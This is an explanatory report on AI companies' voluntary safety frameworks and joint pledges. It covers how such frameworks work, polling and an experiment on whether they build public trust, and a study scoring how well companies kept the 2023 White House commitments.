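# Do AI companies' voluntary risk frameworks build public trust and set norms for other developers?

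## What are voluntary risk frameworks, and what good are they said to do?

A voluntary risk framework, or safety framework, is a policy that an AI company writes for itself and publishes, setting out how it will find, measure and manage severe risks from its models. Most of the companies that write them are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In the first such policy, Anthropic (2023) put the scale of severe risks at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model.

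No law required companies to write the early frameworks. Supporters, including the companies, several governments and some outside researchers, expect the frameworks to make individual models safer, give the public grounds for trusting AI companies, and set a standard that other developers come to follow.

### One model's path through a framework

The steps are similar enough across companies that one invented case can illustrate them. Suppose a developer follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Anthropic has since replaced but which explains the mechanism more plainly than most.

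Before the model exists, staff identify threat models, which are plausible routes from an AI system's abilities to a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, lists the most common as help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A developer might, for example, be worried about biological weapons.

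The framework next sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Companies measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2023 policy used search engines and textbooks as the baseline and excluded other companies' language models, since each company could otherwise excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

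Once a model exists, the developer first checks whether it is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. Under the 2025 rules, a model qualified if its results in risky domains matched a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or if six months of further tuning had accumulated. If either condition is met, the developer runs a comprehensive assessment; otherwise, testing stops. For one earlier Claude model, METR reports, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. The developer must show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If it cannot, it has to act as though the model had reached it.

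That rule matters a lot because results are often unclear. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

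If the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, the framework requires safeguards against misuse by customers, such as automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers. These safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to get round them. The framework also requires security for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters. Anthropic's 2025 standard called for strong protection against non-state thieves. Meanwhile, the developer tests the model again to confirm that it has not reached the next threshold, at which it could substantially help a state weapons programme.

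People inside the company then decide whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations. At Google DeepMind (2025), staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide.

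Last, the company publishes some or all of its findings. Anthropic now issues a Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons. It has committed to bring in an outside reviewer when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company, can also ask for a review.

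Disclosure sometimes comes much earlier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it had reached this conclusion only the night before. "Critical" is the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. It covers abilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

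METR divides frameworks into nine parts: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full ability, a timetable for testing, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Not every framework contains all nine. The update procedure allows a company to change any of the other eight.

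### Company policy, joint pledge, legal duty

A company writes its own framework, while a joint pledge is a shorter text that several companies accept together, usually at a government's invitation. A pledge may include a promise to write a framework. Neither carries its own legal penalty for a company that breaks it.

California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer still writes the contents, including the thresholds, but departing from its own framework now breaks the law.

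Voluntary commitments may still have legal consequences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and has in the past counted broken public promises among them. The policy writer Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, adds that negligence law could also apply. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care often looks at what similar companies do, so a common voluntary practice can become the standard even for a company that never promised anything. Both arguments are about what a regulator or a court could do, and a company considering breaking a promise would have to guess how likely that is.

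### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased weights, and to reward people who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and audio, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to study harms such as bias, and to apply AI to problems like cancer and climate change. Pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect. The text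 contained no capability thresholds and no promise to stop.

Anthropic supplied both two months later, when its first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the safety rules for their level. (In 2026 it replaced that promise with commitments that depend partly on what its competitors do.) Anthropic shared credit for the idea with the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that became METR, and the British government was advocating something similar under the name "responsible capability scaling".

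The British and South Korean governments turned the idea into a joint pledge at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. In the pledge, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation could keep a model below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. Companies could change their approach as the science changed if they publicly explained the changes and the reasons for them. By December 2025 METR counted twelve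 companies with published frameworks.

### The case for acting without a law

The argument for voluntary action starts from how hard AI is to predict. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive said that models improve steadily overall, but particular skills, including dangerous ones, arrive without warning. He asked the audience to imagine a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously acquire a rocket boost. An if-then rule suits that situation because a company can commit to a response without knowing when it will need one.

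Wildeford argues that lawmakers would have to write rules for harms that nobody yet understands well, using new safeguards, and that a bad rule is hard to undo. Trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it works before lawmakers make it compulsory. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and federal regulators later built on them.

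Few people who make this case offer frameworks as an alternative to law. Amodei called them "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it", and the White House described its pledges as a first step towards binding obligations. The claims about trust and norms are about what frameworks achieve before there is binding law, and partly about how they help bring it about.

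In the White House document, the companies agree that red-teaming is essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI". The document also gives them a duty to "earn the people's trust". OpenAI lists building trust among the aims of its framework and consults outside experts partly "to build confidence that we are meeting our commitments". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was more careful in the British government's Seoul announcement, where he expected the commitments to help people judge whether individual companies were doing enough. By that standard, a framework would succeed if it exposed a careless company, even though public confidence in that company would fall.

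Anthropic's own documents contain the fullest statement of the claim that these frameworks set norms for other developers. The 2025 policy calls the company's approach to risk "proportional, iterative, and exportable", where exportable means that other companies can adopt it. By publishing a working example, Anthropic aimed to "set a new industry standard that encourages widespread adoption of similar frameworks", and in time to offer material for regulators. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government's 2023 summit, the company hoped that adoption across the leading laboratories would create a "race to the top".

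If a developer may not train its next model until it has finished the safeguards for it, its commercial interest in moving forward gives it a reason to finish them. The mechanism is harder to see between companies than within one. Publishing a template makes imitation easier for a rival that already wants one, but a race to improve safeguards requires rivals to gain something by matching or beating each other's. In its 2026 account of its strategy, Anthropic refers to companies having incentives to improve their safeguards rather than weaken them, but does not specify who would supply those incentives. Possible sources include customers, recruits, insurers and governments.

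Critics doubt that the incentives point that way. Wildeford describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does best by cheating while the others cooperate, yet all do worse if everyone cheats than if nobody does. A company that skips a costly safeguard moves faster and spends less. Let *g* be what it gains that way, *r* what it would lose in sales, staff, reputation or legal trouble if people found out, and *p* the chance that they do. A company that considers only its own advantage will keep the safeguard when

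*p* × *r* > *g*.

The race-to-the-top argument relies on this inequality holding. Published frameworks and outside audits raise *p* because they give observers a text to compare with a company's conduct. Close competition raises *g*. Nothing in a framework determines *r*, which depends on how much other people care.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust here means people's willingness to rely on a company to act safely, as shown by what they say or do. People have to notice and believe a framework for it to build trust, and that trust is worth having only if their belief is correct.

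Hardly anyone outside the field will read a safety framework, but a journalist or a regulator may, and the public may form a view from what they report. Trust that comes from another source, such as finding a company's chatbot pleasant and useful, would not support the claim that frameworks build trust. A poll that asks only about trust in general does not separate the two.

A company's commitments can be hard to believe because the company writes the rules, applies them and can rewrite them. Wildeford argues that reputation helps hold companies to public promises, because they know that people are watching and that backsliding may bring outrage and government action. Wildeford concedes that this works only while people do watch, and gives a counterexample. After protests by its staff in 2018, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it dropped the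 commitment, citing competition and world politics.

Surveys can measure whether people trust a company, but not whether that trust is warranted, which depends on how the company behaves. The public may trust a company that ignores its framework, or distrust one that follows it fully. Misplaced trust is probably the more dangerous error, because people who feel reassured have less reason to press for outside checks or laws. A finding that frameworks raise trust would therefore count in their favour only alongside evidence about how companies behave, and that evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found companies inconsistent in keeping earlier voluntary commitments.

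Even a company that keeps every promise can release something dangerous if the promises are weak. Bengio and colleagues note that developers lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities with the harm they could do. Companies can also revise their promises. Anyone who relied in 2023 on Anthropic's promise to pause was also relying, perhaps without realising it, on the company's judgement about when to amend that promise.

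### A norm or only a pattern

A norm is a practice that developers follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who don't. Voluntary frameworks can create a norm only if rivals see the practice, have some reason to copy it, copy its substance, and keep following it even when doing so is against their interests.

The frameworks are public, so a competitor can read another company's thresholds in an afternoon, though it cannot see how hard that company tried to find dangerous abilities in its tests. Copying a framework's substance takes much more than copying its form. A company adopts the practice when it publishes a framework or signs a pledge, and it complies when it does what the text requires. People tend to quote adoption figures because adoption takes little effort and is easy to count, but a framework with vague thresholds and no conditions for halting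 counts the same as a strict one.

Twelve strict and similar frameworks would not prove that a norm exists either. People can behave alike without one, as when everyone in a rainy city carries an umbrella though nobody enforces it. AI companies might publish similar documents because a law requires all of them to. Governments have begun to impose such requirements, and Anthropic lists California, New York and the European Union. Companies might also publish them because large customers ask for risk documentation before they buy. The documents could also resemble each other because they draw on the same earlier work, which is plausible because Anthropic drew on work by ARC Evals.

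The timing of adoption raises the same difficulty. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit in February 2025, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 that had all appeared at about the same time. Those companies had promised in Seoul to publish by that summit. Their punctuality shows that a deadline with governments watching can get companies to publish. It is much weaker evidence that they would have followed Anthropic's example unprompted, or that any of them would think worse of a competitor that had not published one.

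Better evidence would come from cases that the other explanations don't cover, such as a developer following a framework when no law requires it and no customers ask for it, or when doing so means losing ground to a rival. It would also help to know how developers treat one that departs from the shared practice, and whether that developer feels obliged to explain itself. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, that would be some evidence that Anthropic's example had been restraining them, though companies that had wanted to loosen their policies anyway would behave in much the same way.

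## Do voluntary frameworks raise public trust in AI companies?

Most Americans like the idea of AI companies making safety promises, but most do not trust the companies. Pollsters found both attitudes within weeks of the 2023 White House commitments and got similar results in 2026.

### Support for the promise, doubt about the company

YouGov polled 1,001 American voters from 18 to 21 July 2023, finishing on the day the White House announced the commitments. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 82% said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Creating a federal agency to regulate it was supported by 56% and opposed by 14%. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, commissioned the poll, so the questions may lean that way. The poll is still a useful measure of opinion before the pledges could have changed many minds.

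A month later, Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reported that most Americans supported the companies' agreement to adopt safeguards, and that most thought the commitments made a good future with AI more likely. But the same respondents did not trust companies to develop AI responsibly, had little faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it, and wanted the agreements to be more than voluntary.

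These answers are consistent, since a person can welcome a promise from a company they distrust, perhaps because of that distrust. Approval of a pledge is therefore weak evidence that the pledge has raised trust. To test whether it had, Ipsos would have had to ask people the same question before and after they learned of the commitments, or compare people who knew of them with people who didn't.

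Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports how 1,690 US adults, surveyed on 18 and 19 June 2026, saw the motives behind regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of those surveyed, 43% thought the proposals mainly benefit the companies, 9% thought they mainly protect the public, 15% saw the two motives as equal, and 33% said they did not know enough to judge. Among those who gave a view, almost two in three thought the companies were acting mainly out of self-interest.

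People might judge a safety framework more kindly than they judged these proposed regulations, though Verasight did not ask about this. The answer that 43% chose describes companies as shaping regulation to favour established firms, and a company that restrains only itself gains no such advantage over newcomers.

In the same survey, 89% supported requiring companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% supported requiring independent outsiders to review those systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the government power to block a risky system. Frameworks already offer some disclosure and outside review, but at the company's discretion. The public appears to support these measures and to want them required by law, as Ipsos also found in 2023.

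Support in those majorities is probably less firm than it looks. The published answers on disclosure range from strong support to strong opposition and add up to 100%, so none of them were recorded as unsure. On the questions where Verasight let people say they were unsure or uninformed, between a third and more than half did.

Two other polls from 2026 covered the companies' character more directly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents results from a Morning Consult poll of 1,048 US adults, conducted on 6 May. Only 13% agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products, and 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks. A third agreed that companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Even the most popular positive statement, that AI companies make information easier to access, had only 31%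 agreement, so the 87% who did not agree that the companies are sincere do not necessarily think they are insincere.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. It also found that 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

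### Trust over time

If frameworks raise trust on a large scale, surveys that repeat a question should show some sign of it. Three American series cover part of the period since companies began publishing frameworks. Pew Research Center (2026) asks about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup asks about trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, in *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) and its successor, *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Laughlin reports Morning Consult's tracking of average net trust in ten AI brands, where net trust is the share of adults who trust a brand to do the right thing minus the share who do not.

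| Series | Measure, US adults | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% (August 2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 21% (2023), 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
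| Laughlin | Average net trust in ten AI brands | 6.2 (January 2025), 12.1 (October 2025) | 8.5 (April 2026) |

Pew's question is the closest of these to the claim that frameworks build trust. In both years, 8% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the companies, and no other answer shifted by more than two percentage points. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks during this period.

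Gallup's series is more encouraging for supporters, at least up to 2025. Trust rose by ten points in the two years after the White House commitments and Anthropic's first policy. But Gallup asks about businesses in general, so respondents might be thinking of banks, shops or employers, hardly any of which have a safety framework. The improvement also stopped. Among adults under 30, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

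Other recent polls measure how people feel about AI in general. In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The centre's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten want the US government to make human control of AI a priority. A June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. People can worry more about a technology without changing their opinion of the companies behind it, but a company trying to earn trust in these years faced a public that was increasingly worried about AI.

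People outside the English-speaking countries are more positive about AI. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, a Gallup report on 37 countries, Diego-Rosell (2026) found that optimism about AI outweighs concern overall, that trust varies widely, and that worry is high in Western countries. Laughlin reports from Morning Consult's tracking that net trust in ChatGPT rose between April 2025 and April 2026 by 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 4.6 in Britain. It fell by 1.4 points in the United States, 3.1 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia.

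OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the same in Indonesia and Australia, so it cannot by itself explain why trust rose in one country and fell in the other. Local news coverage, earlier attitudes to technology companies and the usefulness of the product are more likely explanations. The framework might still have helped a little everywhere, or in some places where the press reported on it, but these figures could not show that.

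### Why a trend cannot isolate the effect

Frameworks could have raised confidence even though it stayed flat between Pew's two surveys. If they raised it by five points while bad news about AI lowered it by five, Pew would have recorded no change, but confidence would have been five points lower without the frameworks. Nobody can observe that lower level, because there is no comparison group of Americans unaffected by the frameworks.

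Other news may also have affected trust. Laughlin connects the decline since October 2025 with reports of layoffs that employers attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The decline coincided with those stories, but Laughlin does not separate their influence from that of other factors. Chatbot use also grew, from 31% of American adults in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. People often come to trust products they use, so a rise in trust would not have been clear evidence that the frameworks had raised it, either.

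Comparing companies in the same country over the same year removes some of this noise. In Laughlin's figures for the year to April 2026, net trust rose by 6 points for Google's Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI, 5 for Meta AI and 5.5 for xAI. All five companies had published frameworks by the start of that year, so having one evidently does not prevent a loss of trust and cannot by itself explain a gain. A stronger test would compare a company that published its first framework halfway through the series with a similar company that did not.

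In early 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. If many consumers had been relying on that promise, trust in the company should have fallen by April, but net trust was slightly higher than a year before. Anthropic may have gained trust for other reasons and lost a little for this one, but the simpler explanation is that few consumers knew about the promise.

### How many people have heard of a framework?

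The overall effect of a framework on public opinion depends on two quantities. Let *a* be the share of people who know about it, directly or through the news, and *e* the average change in the chance that one of those people trusts the company. The change in the share of the whole public that trusts the company is then

*a* × *e*.

If 5% of adults knew about frameworks, and knowing made each of them 20 percentage points more likely to trust the companies, public trust would rise by one point. Pew's margin of error on a single survey is 1.6 points, so the survey could miss the effect even though it was large for the people who knew about frameworks.

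Those figures are invented, because the polls above measure *a* only indirectly. None of them included a question on whether people had heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, or could tell a safety framework from a privacy policy. They do show that many people know little about the companies. In Morning Consult's surveys of March and April 2026, 73% of US adults answered "don't know" or had no opinion when asked whether they trusted Anthropic. The figure for OpenAI was 44%, and the average across the brands was 58%. People can know of a company without having an opinion of it, but such people are unlikely to have followed the revisions to its safety policy.

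Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic, which had published the first framework, more to determine whether an AI model was safe. 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Among those with an opinion, roughly two in three therefore preferred the government's judgement. The result measures familiarity with one disagreement and is weak evidence about frameworks in general.

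Awareness of AI itself has grown much faster than this. Pew found that 48% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI in February 2026, up from 26% in December 2022, and only 3% had heard nothing. When asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots. The public seems to have learned about AI mainly as a set of products, and a company's reputation probably depends more on those products than on its policy documents.

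Most people have probably never considered a safety framework, so the polls cannot show that the public has evaluated these frameworks and found them unconvincing.

### An experiment on what earns trust

Unlike the polls, an experiment can control what each participant knows about a company. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) did this in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* by using short descriptions of invented companies. They recruited participants in Singapore through Telegram groups and ran online sessions in February 2024 until 600 people had completed the experiment.

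Each description covered five features of a company, and each feature had three possible levels.

- **Standards:** the company follows its own internal standards, national industry standards, or international industry standards.
- **Transparency:** it gives no explanations of how its technology works, selective explanations, or full ones.
- **Benevolence:** it has no vision of its technology's benefits for society and ignores customers' feedback, has the vision but ignores the feedback, or has the vision and uses the feedback to guide development.
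- **Data:** it trains its technology on a little public data, a lot of public data, or a little data that it designed for the task.
- **Reliability:** the technology works only in standard environments, in some complex ones as well, or in a wide variety of them.

Five features with three levels each give 3⁵, or 243, possible companies. That was too many for one person to grade, so the researchers divided them among nine groups of participants, with 27 companies per group. Every participant first graded 13 practice companies without knowing they were practice. The main analysis covers the 27 that followed, for a total of 16,200 grades.

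The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature adds to the grade when the others stay the same. The starting point is a company with the lowest level of everything, which has an estimated grade of 2.865. These are the amounts to add for each improvement:

| Feature | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.873 | 1.817 |
| Benevolence | 0.689 | 1.524 |
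| Standards | 0.473 | 0.619 |
| Data | 0.430 | 0.021 |
| Reliability | 0.123 | 0.140 |

The article does not give the range of grades participants could award, so the improvements can be compared with one another but not expressed as a share of the scale. Full explanations improved grades about three times as much as international standards did. The figure of 0.021 for specially designed data is too small to distinguish from zero.

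To see how the numbers combine, take a company that works to its own internal standards and gives selective explanations. It has a vision of the benefits to society, ignores customers' feedback, trains on a lot of public data, and makes technology that copes with a wide variety of environments. Its estimated grade is

2.865 + 0 + 0.873 + 0.689 + 0.430 + 0.140 = 4.997.

The zero is for internal standards. If the company adopted international standards instead, its grade would rise by 0.619 to 5.616. If it kept its internal standards and gave full explanations, its grade would rise by 0.944 (1.817 minus 0.873) to 5.941. Doing both would bring it to 6.560. These totals only add up the separate contributions, but the researchers found in further analysis that some features raise the grade more when combined. Full explanations and attention to feedback, for example, together added about 0.4 beyond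 their separate contributions.

Participants also made 20 direct choices between two companies that differed in only two features. They chose a company with full explanations in 72% of its comparisons with companies that had the best level of some other feature, and one with international standards in 58%. When each company had one bad feature, participants were least willing to choose one that explained nothing, followed by one that relied on internal standards.

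A voluntary safety framework most resembles the internal standards in this experiment, because the company writes it. If that comparison holds, the result is discouraging for frameworks, since participants rated internal standards lowest. A joint pledge such as the Seoul commitments is harder to classify, because it is international and governments helped arrange it, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

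However, the experiment cannot show that internal standards are useless, because every company in it had standards of some kind. Internal standards were the baseline, so the experiment measured only the extra trust that comes from replacing a company's own rules with somebody else's. Internal standards might have raised trust a good deal compared with having no policy, but the design could not have detected this.

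Whether those standards are national or international seems to matter less. International standards added 0.146 more than national ones in the main analysis, but national standards added more in the practice rounds (0.522 versus 0.396). Participants may have cared mainly that the standards came from outside the company.

The large effect of explanations is better news for companies that publish frameworks, though explaining how a technology works is different from explaining how a company tests it for danger. Prissé and colleagues point out that the descriptions did not indicate that participants would understand the explanations. They suggest that people are reassured when others can examine the technology and share their conclusions. If so, a framework that hardly anyone reads could still raise trust, provided people know that it is public and that competent outsiders have checked it.

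Several things limit how far the result applies to real companies. Participants knew nothing about the invented companies except five short statements, each of which they had reason to accept as true. People who hear a real announcement from OpenAI or Meta may already have an opinion of the company and may not believe what it tells them. Participants also saw the same features repeatedly across 40 descriptions, which would have drawn their attention to differences they might otherwise have ignored. None of the statements mentioned severe risks, capability thresholds or a promise to stop, and no participant learned afterwards that a company had broken its word.

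The location matters too. In a study by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by Axios, 60% of people in Singapore had confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States. Official standards may raise trust more where people have more confidence in the government. The participants were also young (32 on average) and well educated (two-thirds had a university-level education).

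A direct test would show a real pledge to a random half of a large sample and ask everyone how much they would rely on the company. An additional group could read the pledge along with an outside auditor's report on whether the company had kept it, to show whether people respond to the pledge itself or to evidence that it was kept. None of the polls here did this, and Prissé and colleagues did not use real pledges. It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment.

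### Whom people would trust instead

American surveys also show a preference for outside standards, but not for any one institution. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. They first asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest score and 78% gave a six or more.

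The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were a foreign government, the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. The most common answer was none of the above, which the researchers read mostly as a sign that people had no opinion yet, although some respondents may have meant it literally. Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and smaller groups picked private firms and the US government.

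People who cared more about monitoring were less inclined to leave it to companies. Each extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above", and about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership (converted from the study's regression coefficients, −0.097 and 0.208). The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, income and views about competition with China. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards private firms and the US government.

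The question's wording makes the result harder to interpret. Managing and operating a system is different from overseeing it, and someone might sensibly want a private company to run a model and a public body to inspect it. Respondents with that view had no good way to express it. The researchers chose the wording because they thought the public would find it easier to say who should run the systems than how to govern them.

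The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, commissioned a poll asking US adults who should determine how such AI develops. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations in the top three places, and technology companies fourth. Although the institute has a strong position on the issue, its respondents, like the RAND panel, favoured bodies that are neither a company nor a single government acting alone.

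Attitudes toward the government are less consistent. In Verasight's survey, 49% of respondents thought the government should generally have the final say when it and AI companies disagree over safety, and 16% thought the companies should. Yet Pew's respondents had less confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively than in companies to develop it responsibly. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey, net trust to use AI responsibly was −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government.

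The results differ partly because some questions were about using AI responsibly, others about regulating it effectively, and others about who should have the last word in a dispute. A person may want the government to hold a power that they expect it to use badly, because the alternative would be to leave that power with the companies. Support for outside control of AI is therefore not the same as trust in the government. A company that hopes to earn trust can appoint independent reviewers, an idea with very broad support, without waiting for a law. None of these surveys measured whether people would trust a reviewer whom the company had chosen and paid.

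### Investors, business customers and officials

All of these results describe the general public, the audience least likely to read a safety framework. Investors, companies that buy AI services, insurers and government officials have stronger reasons to read one and can pay experts to interpret it. None of the surveys above reported results for these groups separately. Morning Consult found that AI companies had a net trust score of +11 among Americans earning at least $100,000 a year and −22 among those earning less than $50,000. Investors and senior managers are more common in the higher-income group, but so are people who benefit from AI at work, and there is no evidence linking this group's trust to frameworks.

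Business customers have narrower questions about a framework than voters do. A hospital buying an AI model needs to know how the supplier tests it, who is responsible if it fails, and whether an update could change its behaviour. A framework about biological weapons and the automation of AI research may answer few of these questions, though it could still reassure the hospital that the supplier keeps records and has someone in charge of risk. An investor might read the same document for signs of future costs, since keeping a promise to delay a dangerous model would also delay the income from it.

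Officials' views are better documented. The legislators behind California's Senate Bill 53 evidently thought that company-written frameworks were useful but that a company's promise to follow its own was not enough. Ipsos found a similar view among the public in 2023.

These audiences can strengthen a company's incentive to keep its promises, because they can increase what it loses by breaking them. A company could lose a great deal if a large customer cancels a contract or an official opens an investigation, but it loses almost nothing from the reaction of consumers who have never heard of the safeguard. The best evidence that these audiences trust frameworks would be their actions, such as customers requiring a supplier by contract to follow its framework, or insurers charging less to companies whose compliance an outsider has confirmed.

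## Do companies do what their frameworks and pledges say?

There is little independent evidence on whether AI companies keep their safety promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standard external audit exists. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on what companies publish about themselves, so their studies show how far an outsider can confirm that a company keeps its promises. Information about what happens inside the companies has come mainly from accidents and from staff who talk to reporters.

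### The White House pledges, scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the pledge's eight commitments. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

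One indicator, for example, covered the companies' promise to include the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in their public reports on new models. Amazon scored 0 because it had described its testing, which used both staff and outsiders, but had not published the results. Anthropic had published results for Claude 3.5 and scored 1.

Two researchers scored every item separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), though two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording, which makes it hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "protect children".

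The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple, which had signed five months earlier, scored lowest, at 13%. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five had published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

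The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was closer to what the first group already did. If so, those companies would have done much of what they pledged anyway. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can show how well their conduct matched the pledge but not how much the pledge changed it.

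Security for model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The companies had promised to store weights securely, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The study's detailed table gives Palantir full marks here, which would raise the average to 23%, still the lowest of any commitment, and leave 10 companies at zero.

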